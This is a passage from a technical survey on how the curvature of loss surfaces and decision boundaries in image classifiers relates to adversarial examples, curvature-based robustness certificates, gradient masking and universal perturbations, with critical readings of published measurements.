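With m = 100, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this is 5.6, whereas the flat theorem gives 165 for the same m and δ. The value is smaller because a straight sideways step from the image soon leaves a region that curves around the image, but never crosses a flat boundary parallel to the step. The proof also shows how to find a perturbation, since random vectors from the subspace are likely to work. The guaranteed share of fooled images is 1 − δ − β, where β is an upper bound on the share of directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature.

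The main inequality in the printed model is reversed. As written, the unperturbed image would count as mislabelled when κ is small. The model also omits the factor of ½ from the second-order approximation, so κ = 0.1 corresponds to a circle of radius 5, not 10.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that trained networks have such shared directions, and they attribute the networks' vulnerability to universal perturbations to large curvature. This explanation does not extend to ordinary adversarial examples, because the theorem takes the distance to the nearest boundary as given. Two networks could be equally easy to fool with a perturbation made for each image, yet differ greatly in how easily a single perturbation shared across images fools them.

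### Curvature and depth

Depth can produce curvature before training. Poole and colleagues analysed networks with random weights and found that each layer brings nearby inputs closer together when the weights are small and pushes them apart when the weights are large. With large weights, the curvature of the function the network computes grows exponentially with depth, but not with width. A decision boundary that is flat in the space of the last hidden layer can then be strongly curved in the space of images.

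The chain rule gives the mechanism. For functions of one variable, the second derivative of f(g(x)) is

f″(g)·(g′)² + f′(g)·g″.

If a network is written as f(g(x)), where g is the earlier layers, its second derivative includes the curvature of f multiplied by the square of g's slope, so stretching in the early layers amplifies any bend in the later ones. Results for random networks show only how much curvature depth can produce, since training could reduce or increase it.

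In a small check on trained networks, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of F at test images of handwritten digits and averaged the highest values over pairs of classes. For networks with sigmoid activations, these averages were 7.2 with two layers, 19.2 with three and 87.0 with four. They did not divide these values by the gradient, so part of the increase may come from larger logits.

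### From a bound to a certificate

The lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is not a guarantee, because the curvature may be higher a short way from the image. It becomes one if somebody proves that the eigenvalues of the Hessian of F never exceed K in size, at any image. Over a distance α, F can then fall by at most ‖∇F‖α + ½Kα², so no adversarial example for that competing class exists within

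R = (√(‖∇F(x)‖² + 2K·F(x)) − ‖∇F(x)‖)/K.

A proven radius of this kind is called a certificate. To cover all mistakes, the certificate must be the smallest R across all competing classes. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derive the formula for R in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. It has the same form as the earlier lower bound, so when F(x) = 1 and ‖∇F(x)‖ = 1, the certified radius is 0.73 for K = 1, 0.36 for K = 10 and 0.13 for K = 100.

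Mustafa and colleagues prove a version in which the limit on curvature need hold only near the image. Let K_R be the largest curvature within a distance R. An adversarial perturbation must then be at least as long as the smaller of R and

F(x)/(‖∇F(x)‖ + ½R·K_R),

and one may choose the R that makes this minimum largest. If the curvature limit is 10 at every distance, the best choice is again 0.36. Their training method does not deliver the guarantee, however. It replaces the maximum over the neighbourhood with the curvature at the image itself, and they tested the resulting networks with attacks.

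A simpler certificate uses only a bound on the slope. If the slope of F never exceeds L, the label cannot change within a distance of F(x)/L from x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) covers networks built to satisfy such a bound and explains that they also need training for a large margin, because their certificates can otherwise be correct but close to zero. A curvature certificate can guarantee a larger distance when the slope at the image is well below the steepest slope elsewhere. With F(x) = 1, ‖∇F(x)‖ = 1 and L = 4, the slope certificate is 0.25, and the curvature certificate is larger whenever K is below 24.

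### How loose the first curvature limits were

Singla and Feizi introduced curvature certificates in a form that can also find the nearest adversarial example exactly. For a number η, they minimise

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηF(x′)

over all images x′. The first term has a curvature of 1 in every direction. As long as η stays between −1/K and 1/K, the second term cannot cancel that curvature, so the sum is bowl-shaped and an ordinary optimiser can find its minimum. The largest minimum over the permitted values of η gives a lower limit on the distance to the boundary. If the solution x′ happens to lie on the boundary, it is provably the closest point there.

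After training with a penalty on K, this exact case occurred for 44% of test digits with a two-layer network, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. Without the penalty, the figures were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The limit K is computed from the weights alone. Each hidden layer contributes one term, the product of three quantities: the activation's largest second derivative, the square of the largest factor by which the earlier layers can stretch a change to the image, and a limit on how strongly the layer can affect F. K is loose because it multiplies the worst cases of successive layers, which may not all occur at the same image. The table compares K with the curvature measured at test images. The networks had 1,024 units per hidden layer, and Singla and Feizi trained them on adversarial examples from their own method.

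| Sigmoid network | Weight of the penalty on K | Measured curvature | Proven limit K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 layers | 0 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 layers | 0 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 4 layers | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6 |

The ratios may overstate the looseness, because the curvature away from the test images could be higher than the measured values. Even so, the limits are useless in practice for the deeper networks when they are trained without the penalty. Without it, the four-layer network had an average certified radius of 0.0045. Adding the penalty raised this to 1.05 and lowered accuracy only from 98.4% to 97.4%.

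A missing certificate does not show that a network is vulnerable. Singla and Feizi trained a four-layer network on PGD examples, and 96.3% of the test digits withstood their attack at an l2 limit of 0.5, but the curvature method certified none of them at that radius.

The certificates cover fully connected networks with smooth activations. They don't cover ReLU networks, except two-layer ones, for which there is a special method. Unless stated otherwise, the published radii are computed only against the class with the second-highest logit. That class usually gives the smallest radius, but a complete guarantee requires checking the others too. On CIFAR-10, where such simple networks perform poorly, a penalised two-layer network had an accuracy of 45.4% and a certified accuracy of 26.5% at a radius of 0.5.

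### Later limits on curvature

Entesari and colleagues extended the approach to convolutional networks and to residual networks, in which a layer's output includes a copy of its input. They pass a limit on the slope and a limit on the curvature from layer to layer, combining them with the chain rule above. If every layer has a slope limit of 2 and a curvature limit of 1, the network's curvature limit is 1 with one layer, 6 with two, 28 with three, 120 with four and 523,776 with ten. If each layer's slope limit is 1 instead, the curvature limits add up, so ten layers give a limit of 10. For this reason, Entesari and colleagues recommend building the network from layers whose slope cannot exceed 1.

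The method applies to networks whose gradient changes at a bounded rate, even if the second derivative doesn't exist everywhere. It therefore covers ELU networks but not ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions.

On CIFAR-10, a naturally trained convolutional network classified 80.0% of test images correctly but had a certified accuracy of zero. A network of the same design, trained with a curvature penalty, had an accuracy of 61.2% and a certified accuracy of 49.5% at an l2 radius of 36/255, falling to 17.0% at three times that radius. The smaller radius is 36 on the 0–255 pixel scale, whereas a change within the usual l∞ limit of 8 can have an l2 length of 443. A change of length 36 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by 0.65.

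For networks trained this way, the certificates can be nearly tight. One fully connected network labelled 56.2% of test images correctly. At a radius of 36/255, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of images, and 48.5% withstood PGD, so the true robust accuracy lies within a range of 1.3 percentage points. Their own upper bound is higher, at 49.7%, because they rule out only images for which the curvature limit itself proves that an adversarial example exists, although a successful PGD attack proves this too.

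The remaining drawback is lower accuracy on unmodified images, and the large networks that achieve high accuracy are also the hardest to bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that multiplying the slope limits of successive layers can give an arbitrarily loose bound for standard networks such as ResNet-110. Curvature limits that use the squares of these products have the same weakness.

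Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, reduce the dependence on a worst-case K by using the actual Hessian at the input. Applied to F, their bound limits the fall over a distance α to

‖∇F‖α + ½λα² + ⅙Tα³.

Here λ is the strongest downward curvature of F at the image (zero if there is none), and T is a proven limit on how fast the Hessian can change with distance. The cubic term allows for curvature increasing away from the image. With F(x) = 1, ‖∇F‖ = 1, K = 100, λ = 10 and T = 1,000, the certified radius rises from 0.13 using K alone to 0.16 using λ and T. This bound is guaranteed to improve on the one based on K only for distances up to 3(K − λ)/T, which is 0.27 here.

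Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on a small network that steers a simulated quadrotor from six input values, not on an image classifier. Their program splits the set of possible inputs into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. At the looser of two tolerances, the new bound reduced the number of boxes from 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At the tighter tolerance, it reduced the number of boxes from 1.6 million to 435,000 but the running time only from 555 to 531 seconds.

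This method would be hard to scale to images. For l∞ limits, it replaces the box of permitted changes with the ball that surrounds it, which multiplies the curvature term by the number of inputs. That factor is 6 for the quadrotor and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

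## The loss surface of naturally and adversarially trained networks

If two networks have equally steep losses, the one whose loss curves upwards more has the shorter adversarial perturbations. Whether this explains real networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how curved their losses are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by measuring the curvature of the same network's loss before and after training on adversarial examples.

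### Curvature profiles before and after fine-tuning

They started with a naturally trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers. They then trained it on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Fine-tuning an existing network instead of training a second one from scratch limits the other differences between the two versions. At 100 random test images, they computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian by finite differences and averaged the sorted lists.

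Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning strongly reduced the curvature on both datasets.

The small number of large eigenvalues is expected because the exact Hessian of a ten-class ReLU network such as this one has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. The reduction in curvature is more informative, but raw curvature depends on the network's confidence. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, which raises the exact curvature at correctly labelled images but can lower a finite-difference estimate taken over a long step. Without knowing the step size used for these profiles, we cannot rule out that the scale of the logits explains some of the reduction.

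### The gradient and the most curved direction

An attacker usually starts along the gradient, so the curvature of the loss in that direction matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector. Averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. They put the typical value for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions at about 0.02.

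That comparison overstates the significance of the first figure. In a ReLU network, the gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J holds the logit gradients, p the class probabilities and y the correct label. Both this gradient and every eigenvector of the exact Hessian with a nonzero eigenvalue lie in the space spanned by the differences between logit gradients. For ten classes, this space has at most nine dimensions, and two random directions in nine dimensions have an average cosine of 0.27. The value of 0.43 is only moderately above that, while 0.90 is far above it.

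The softmax may explain the increase to 0.90. If only one competing class has an appreciable probability, the exact Hessian has one dominant eigenvector, and the gradient points along it. Fine-tuning may therefore have left only one such class for most images, without otherwise changing how the logits vary.

The loss curves along the gradient both before and after fine-tuning. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the curvature along the gradient is at least the largest eigenvalue times the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the corresponding eigenvector. On average, this is at least 18% of the largest eigenvalue before fine-tuning and at least 81% afterwards. Fine-tuning also reduced the largest eigenvalue, so the larger share does not imply a larger curvature.

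### The gap between simple and complex attacks

Comparing attacks gives indirect evidence about curvature over the distances they cover. If the loss were linear within the l∞ limit, PGD's extra steps would gain nothing over FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked both versions of the CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
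|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, adapted to l∞ | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty PGD steps lowered the original network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points more than FGSM did, but lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by only 4.1 points more. FGSM caused 62% as many errors as PGD on the original network and 90% as many on the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned network is more robust, but FGSM, the simpler attack, works almost as well on it as PGD does.

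Only some kinds of curvature produce this gap. In the linear two-class model from the earlier sections, the loss curves upwards, but the signs of its gradient are the same everywhere, so FGSM and PGD find the same perturbation. A gap appears when the gradient turns far enough for some of its components to change sign. The original network's gradient must therefore turn substantially when pixel values change by at most 4, which measuring curvature only at the image could not establish.

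Yao and colleagues found a smaller gap in another naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 15.3% under FGSM and 4.5% under a ten-step version of the attack. They also trained robust versions of this network, but tested them on adversarial examples made against the original network, so those results cannot show whether adversarial training closes the gap.

### Transformers trained on ImageNet

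Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured both raw and normalised curvature at a much larger scale. They compared three versions of the base-size Swin Transformer, a vision transformer, on 224 by 224 ImageNet images. One was trained naturally, and one was trained adversarially with three PGD steps. The third was trained without adversarial examples, but with a penalty on the size of the input gradient that kept the slope of its loss small.

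They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, and limited perturbations to an l∞ norm of 4/255. The table gives their average for each geometric measure over 3,200 images, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue, absolute | Normalised curvature |
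|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 84.2% | 0.0% | 28.7 (93.8) | 10⁶ (10⁷) | 10⁴ (10⁵) |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.31 (0.67) | 0.79 (3.25) | 2.15 (1.72) |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.31 (0.44) | 0.75 (1.71) | 2.17 (1.83) |

Normalised curvature is more than three orders of magnitude lower in the robust networks, so their Hessians are not small only because the overall scale of their loss is small. The natural network's values vary widely between images, with a standard deviation ten times the mean, but the standard error over 3,200 images is only about 18% of the mean, far too little to account for the difference.

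Of the two robust networks, the adversarially trained one had slightly higher normalised curvature than the one trained with a gradient penalty. This surprised Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues because the adversarially trained network is the more robust of the two. But the difference is 0.02 and each average has a standard error of about 0.03, so the published figures are too imprecise to rank the two networks reliably by curvature.

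Low normalised curvature does not guarantee that the robust networks are close to linear over the distance of an attack. The relative error of the linear approximation is at most half the normalised curvature times the length of the perturbation. At a curvature of 2.17, this bound reaches 100% at a length of 0.92. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 6.1, which is too long for the bound to be useful.

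### From a point to the distance of an attack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured how far the loss departs from linear over a finite distance. They drew two random perturbations within the 4/255 limit, picked a point on the line between them and compared the loss there with the value given by linear interpolation. Over 10,000 images, the mean squared difference was 0.00355 for the natural network, 0.0000186 for the one with the gradient penalty and 0.0000082 for the adversarially trained one.

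If we take square roots, the natural network's loss deviates from a straight line about 21 times as much as the adversarially trained network's. The largest eigenvalues of their Hessians differ by a factor of more than a million. If both losses were quadratic over this range and their eigenvalues followed a similar pattern, the two ratios would be about equal. The natural network's exact Hessian therefore probably reflects bends in the loss that are too small to persist over the distance of an attack. But the perturbations here were random, so the factor of 21 may not hold along adversarial directions.

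This measurement does separate the two robust networks in the expected order. So does a third, in which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example, made with five PGD steps. At the image, the two networks had similar gradients and similar normalised curvature. A short way along the line, the curvature of the network with the gradient penalty rose well above that of the adversarially trained one, and its loss became higher too. In both networks, the gradient grew considerably on the way to the adversarial example. The loss therefore bends upwards along adversarial directions even in robust networks, though the researchers estimated the curvature with only two rounds of power iteration.

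Adversarial training also reduced the slope, by enough to matter on its own. For another pair of Swin networks of the same size, the absolute values of the gradient components summed to an average of 3,892 after natural training and 37.4 after adversarial training. If the loss were linear, FGSM at 4/255 would raise it by 61 for the naturally trained network and 0.59 for the adversarially trained one. Both increases are about 4.4 times as large if the gradients refer to the network's rescaled pixel values. For comparison, guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. A few very steep images may dominate the average for the naturally trained network, but a typical naturally trained network of this kind may be vulnerable even without curvature, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued.

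Multi-step attacks still have an advantage on robust ImageNet networks. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 40.0% under ten-step PGD to 35.0%, and of the base-size Swin network from 59.3% to 56.2%. These differences do not measure curvature alone, because AutoAttack also uses other loss functions.

The more recent *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* studies the stability of attributions, which are maps of the pixels that influenced a decision. It uses a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper divides each eigenvalue by √(1 + ‖∇z‖²), where ∇z is the gradient of a logit. This reduces the eigenvalues of steep functions much more than those of shallow ones, since the divisor is about 29 for a gradient of length 28.7 but only 1.05 for one of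 length 0.31. The results would therefore not be directly comparable with the normalised curvatures above, even for the same images.

### Networks whose curvature does not track their robustness

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a simple link between curvature and robustness. They trained the same small CIFAR-10 network eight times with different batch sizes (the number of images used for each weight update). They computed the top eigenvalue of the exact input Hessian and attacked the networks using FGSM with a limit of 0.02, about 5 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives their averages for test images and the ratio of the first two measures.

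| Batch size | Top input eigenvalue | Gradient length | Ratio | Accuracy under FGSM | Top weight eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200.7 | 20.4 | 9.8 | 30.4% | 33 |
| 32 | 234.5 | 23.6 | 10.0 | 31.2% | 45 |
| 64 | 195.0 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 32.6% | 48 |
| 128 | 128.1 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 25.2% | 138 |
| 256 | 132.4 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 20.0% | 338 |
| 512 | 100.0 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 12.9% | 886 |
| 1,024 | 146.9 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 8.4% | 2,372 |
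| 2,048 | 240.2 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 3.8% | 3,769 |

The network trained with batches of 512 has half the input curvature and half the input gradient of the one trained with batches of 16, but it is less than half as accurate under attack. On unmodified test images, their accuracies are similar, at 79.3% and 77.7%. Across all eight networks, the rank correlation between input curvature and accuracy under attack is only 0.10. Yao and colleagues concluded that neither the input Hessian nor the input gradient correlates with robustness.

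Confidence can explain why the lower raw curvature brought no benefit, but not why robustness fell. It shrinks slope and curvature by about the same factor at correctly labelled images, which fits the similar ratios of curvature to slope in the networks trained with batches of 16 and 512 (9.8 and 9.6). Accuracy, however, falls from 30.4% to 12.9% between these two networks. Over all eight networks, the rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy is −0.62, which at least has the expected sign.

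The same correction, dividing curvature by the slope, fails for a second network design. As the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048, accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 16% and the ratio fell from 16.8 to 14.5, so more curvature went with more robustness even after the correction.

The choice of attack may explain some of the remaining contradiction. FGSM works badly when the gradient of the loss changes direction quickly, so a naturally trained network with a curved loss can keep some accuracy under FGSM and lose nearly all of it under PGD, as the original ResNet-18 did. Yao and colleagues state that a ten-step attack made no difference in this experiment, but in the other network mentioned above, ten steps cut the remaining accuracy by more than two-thirds. Repeating the comparison with a stronger attack and finite-difference curvature would show whether the contradiction remains.

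Yao and colleagues also tried Hessian-based attacks, which moved the image along H⁻¹∇ℓ instead of ∇ℓ. These were weaker than the corresponding gradient attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network with the 15.3% result, the sign version left 29.6% accuracy. They saw this as consistent with their finding that the input Hessian has no direct link to robustness, and also attributed it to numerical problems caused by the Hessian's low rank. But multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, which steers the attack away from the most curved directions. The attack should therefore also be weaker if curvature helps an attacker.

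### The loss at the adversarial example

The measurements so far mostly describe the loss near the unmodified image. Walter and colleagues followed it along the path of a PGD attack with ten steps and a limit of 8/255, on a naturally trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The same group had introduced the approach in an earlier, empirical paper (Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*). They measured relative sharpness, which for the network's last layer of weights w is

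κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where φ is the list of features that enters this layer. This is a measure of curvature over the weights, scaled by their size. It rose as the image approached the decision boundary, peaked there and then fell almost to zero as the loss continued to climb. Walter and colleagues call the region beyond the peak the "Uncanny Valley", because the network is confident there but wrong.

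This is the same confidence effect, but on the wrong side of the boundary. With two classes, the sum in the formula falls from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.0002 when the wrong class has a probability of 0.9999. The exact input Hessian of a ReLU network shrinks towards zero at such confident predictions for the same reason. Walter and colleagues did not compute this Hessian because they thought it would take too much computation, although the shortcut described earlier needs only ten backward passes for ten classes.

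Where a network is confidently wrong, the loss that an attacker maximises has almost no curvature but is steep as a function of the logits, so "valley" is a misleading word for these regions. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish there, but their derivation gives p − y as the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For a confidently wrong two-class network, this vector has a length of about 1.41, its maximum, compared with 0.71 at the decision boundary. The loss would be flat only if it were measured against the wrong label that the network now predicts.

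The curvature of the loss at an adversarial example therefore depends on where the attack stops. DeepFool stops near the boundary, where the exact curvature is highest. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples often lie well past that peak. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tracked the top input eigenvalue on 1,000 ImageNet images for an attack that uses only the predicted label. The intermediate adversarial examples lay in regions of higher average curvature, and the paper attributes the rapid shortening of the perturbations to this. However, closeness to the boundary could also raise the eigenvalue, whatever the boundary's shape.

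In a preliminary test, Walter and colleagues distinguished unmodified images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy using a single threshold on relative sharpness. An attacker who knew the threshold could probably evade it by stopping at a suitable point between the decision boundary and the confident region.

### When a flat loss only hides the adversarial examples

Walter and colleagues also changed the curvature without changing any predicted label, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a factor s. Raising s from 1 to 100 increased a ResNet-18's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 93%, which matched its accuracy on unmodified images. Relative sharpness at the images fell as measured robustness rose. But every adversarial example found at s = 1 also fooled the scaled networks.

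They attribute the failure of PGD to the lack of curvature, but a linear loss has no curvature either and is easy to attack. The more likely cause is that the computed gradient vanishes. At s = 100, a logit margin of 2 becomes 200, and the softmax gives the other class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, and it shows that low curvature can correlate strongly with accuracy under attack without any real gain in robustness.

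Milder cases occur without deliberate scaling. In tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ten-step PGD failed to fool a naturally trained ResNet-50 on 0.25% of ImageNet images, but AutoAttack fooled it on all of these. The gradient's L1 norm averaged 0.030 on these images, compared with 3,021 on the rest.

Walter and colleagues found the same pattern of flat regions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as in the natural network, but used perturbations 20 times as long to find the regions' edges. The curvature over the last layer's weights was nevertheless similar. The example traces were 0.6 for the natural network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one, so a robust network can have the higher exact curvature at a single image. They attribute the main difference between the networks to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

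### Flatness over the weights

In the batch-size experiment, curvature over the weights correlated with robustness much more strongly than curvature over the pixels did. The rank correlation between weight curvature and accuracy under attack was −0.90. Yao and colleagues caution against generalising from this, using a squared-error model with one input x and one weight θ. The second derivative of the loss (θx − y)² is proportional to x² with respect to the weight and to θ² with respect to the input, so either can be large while the other is small.

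Walter and colleagues prove a limited connection. Suppose that training has converged and that every image has a length of at most 1. Let L be the largest factor by which the layers before the last can stretch a change to the image, and r the smallest length of the feature list. With k classes and m features, a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³).

Lowering the relative sharpness κ reduces the first term but not the second, so even perfect flatness at the image guarantees robustness only within a limited distance. For ten classes, 512 features and r = 1, setting κ to zero guarantees that the loss rises by less than 0.69 within a distance of 0.15 if L = 1, or 0.0015 if L = 10.

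They found such limits in their experiments. As they increased s, the loss stayed nearly constant over a longer part of each attack path and then rose abruptly. Images with lower relative sharpness generally had wider flat regions, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. For the naturally trained networks, these paths had a total l2 length of 0.025. A standard CIFAR-10 attack with an l∞ limit of 8/255 can move an image an l2 distance of up to 1.74, about 70 times as far.

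Among adversarially trained networks, flatness over the weights is more informative. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how flat the loss on adversarial examples is when the weights change. Flatter networks had a lower loss on adversarial test examples, with a correlation of 0.85 across models, and early stopping improved both flatness and test loss. This result may agree with Walter and colleagues' limited guarantee partly because a loss measured on adversarial examples already includes what happens away from the unmodified image. However, smooth activations such as GELU seemed to make the loss flatter without clearly improving robustness.

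## The decision boundary near images and adversarial examples

Measurements of the decision boundary avoid the effects of confidence that complicated the results in the previous section, but they are much rarer. Fawzi and colleagues made some of the earliest measurements on LeNet, a small convolutional network of an early design, and NiN ("Network in Network"), a later convolutional design, both naturally trained on CIFAR-10.

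### A mostly flat boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the closest point on the decision boundary to each of 1,000 randomly chosen validation images and computed the principal curvatures there. On average, nearly all the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the 2018 version of the same work, reports that this bias also appeared in other networks and on ImageNet, so it is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

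Negative curvature means that the boundary curves around the image, but it cannot do so everywhere. If it did, and if each class occupied one connected region, that region would be convex, and any weighted average of images with the same label would keep that label. Fawzi and colleagues found that in ImageNet networks, random mixtures of two images with the same label kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. The regions do seem to be connected. They tested 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings and always found a path between the points that kept the label. On average, the path was only 0.01% longer than a straight line.

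### Curved directions that images share

Fawzi and colleagues next asked whether the boundary curves along the same directions near different images. They pooled the principal directions of greatest curvature from 100 training images and extracted the directions that best represented the pool. At boundary points near 1,000 new images, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Displayed as pictures, these directions are small striped patches that resemble edge detectors.

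The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the image space's dimensions. The table gives the fraction of a perturbation's length that remains after projection onto this subspace.

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (DeepFool) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brightness gradient of the image, which approximates a small shift | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

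The random value matches the geometric prediction of √(200/3,072), or 0.255. Adversarial perturbations lie much more within the subspace. Squared lengths add across perpendicular subspaces, so 0.64 means that 41% of the squared length is inside the subspace and 59% is outside. LeNet also mislabelled many more images when random noise lay within the subspace than when it was perpendicular to it.

The shortest adversarial perturbation of an image meets the decision boundary at a right angle, while the principal curvature directions at that point run along the boundary. The perturbation therefore cannot follow the curved directions at its own image, but it does overlap with those near other images.

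Such an overlap could arise even if curvature did nothing to make a network vulnerable. Suppose that the logit difference F depends on the image only through its responses to a few filters, w₁ to w_q, so that F(x) = φ(w₁·x, …, w_q·x). Writing φₖ and φₖₗ for the first and second derivatives of φ, the chain rule gives

∇F = Σₖ φₖwₖ and H_F = Σₖₗ φₖₗwₖwₗᵀ.

The gradient and every eigenvector of H_F with a nonzero eigenvalue are then combinations of the same filters. A network that responds to a limited set of patterns will be both steep and curved along them, whether an attack exploits the slope or the curvature.

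### Curvature along universal perturbations

The case for a causal role is stronger for universal perturbations, which change the labels of most images. By the theorem described earlier, small ones exist if the boundary curves around most images along a shared set of directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this condition on LeNet. They averaged the second-derivative matrices at boundary points near 100 training images and kept the leading eigenvectors. For 1,000 validation images, the boundary curved strongly around the image along random directions in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors, provided that they kept few enough of them.

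They then used random vectors from the subspace as perturbations, each one-fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool the network on most images. Perturbations from the best of these subspaces fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images. An existing algorithm for finding universal perturbations achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100.

For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew vectors from a subspace built from the perpendiculars to the boundary, and these fooled the network less often. This may be partly because adding a fixed vector moves some images towards a flat boundary and others away from it, so with a linear classifier and two balanced classes, it can change the predicted class of only about half the images. If the boundary wraps around an image, however, a long enough step in either direction crosses it.

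Cross-sections of the boundary gave a second, independent check. The existing algorithm has no geometric condition, but the boundary still curved strongly around the images along the perturbations it found, both for LeNet and for CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

The curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN also partly overlapped. VGG-16's decision boundary also curved around most of the images along a direction taken from the subspace of CaffeNet, another ImageNet network. This may explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often fools another. A single network also has many different universal perturbations. Pairs drawn from the curved subspace were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products below 0.1. Training a network to resist a few perturbations leaves the others available to an attacker.

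### Directions that carry both accuracy and vulnerability

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* shows why protecting a network by removing its most curved directions from every image also reduces its accuracy. For each class, the paper averages the second-derivative matrices of a logit difference at boundary points and takes the eigenvectors of the average as shared directions. It does not remove the component perpendicular to the boundary, so these are the directions in which the logit difference curves most, and the boundary itself may curve somewhat differently.

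Moving an image along one of these directions changes its classification predictably. Adding a faint diamond-striped pattern made NiN classify images of other classes as frogs, and so did subtracting it. A second pattern made NiN classify frogs as something else. The effect depended little on the starting image.

The next experiment projected every image onto a chosen set of directions and measured the network's accuracy on the projected images. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images, while the flattest directions contributed little. The subspaces that supported high accuracy also contained most of the length of adversarial perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and universal attacks. When confined to a subspace, DeepFool found short perturbations only if the subspace was also useful for classification.

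These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial directions are a form of overfitting, because the network uses them successfully on new images. They also weaken the case that curvature is the essential property. Directions computed from DeepFool perturbations alone, which use slopes but no second derivatives, gave the same accuracy pattern in the paper. This would be expected if slope and curvature come from the same filters.

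Discarding some input directions can make a network look more robust than it is. The paper shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, another convolutional network. Accuracy on 2,000 unperturbed images fell only from 57.75% to 55.80%, while the share of labels that DeepFool changed fell from 100% to 32.75%. But multiplying the same perturbations by 5 raised that share to 94.35%, and their norm was still about 1% of the images' norm.

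### Detecting adversarial images by the sign of curvature

Fawzi and colleagues used the bias towards negative curvature to detect adversarial examples. Their detector relies on the fact that when an image crosses the boundary between two classes, the two logits swap roles and every principal curvature at a given boundary point changes sign. A boundary that wraps round an image on one side therefore bulges towards an image on the other.

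DeepFool stops just beyond the boundary, so a natural image and its adversarial version have almost the same nearest boundary point. The sign therefore changes between them nearly automatically. Detection is possible because the sign is so consistent among natural images. With LeNet, 97% of natural images had the expected sign and 96% of adversarial images had the opposite one. With NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%.

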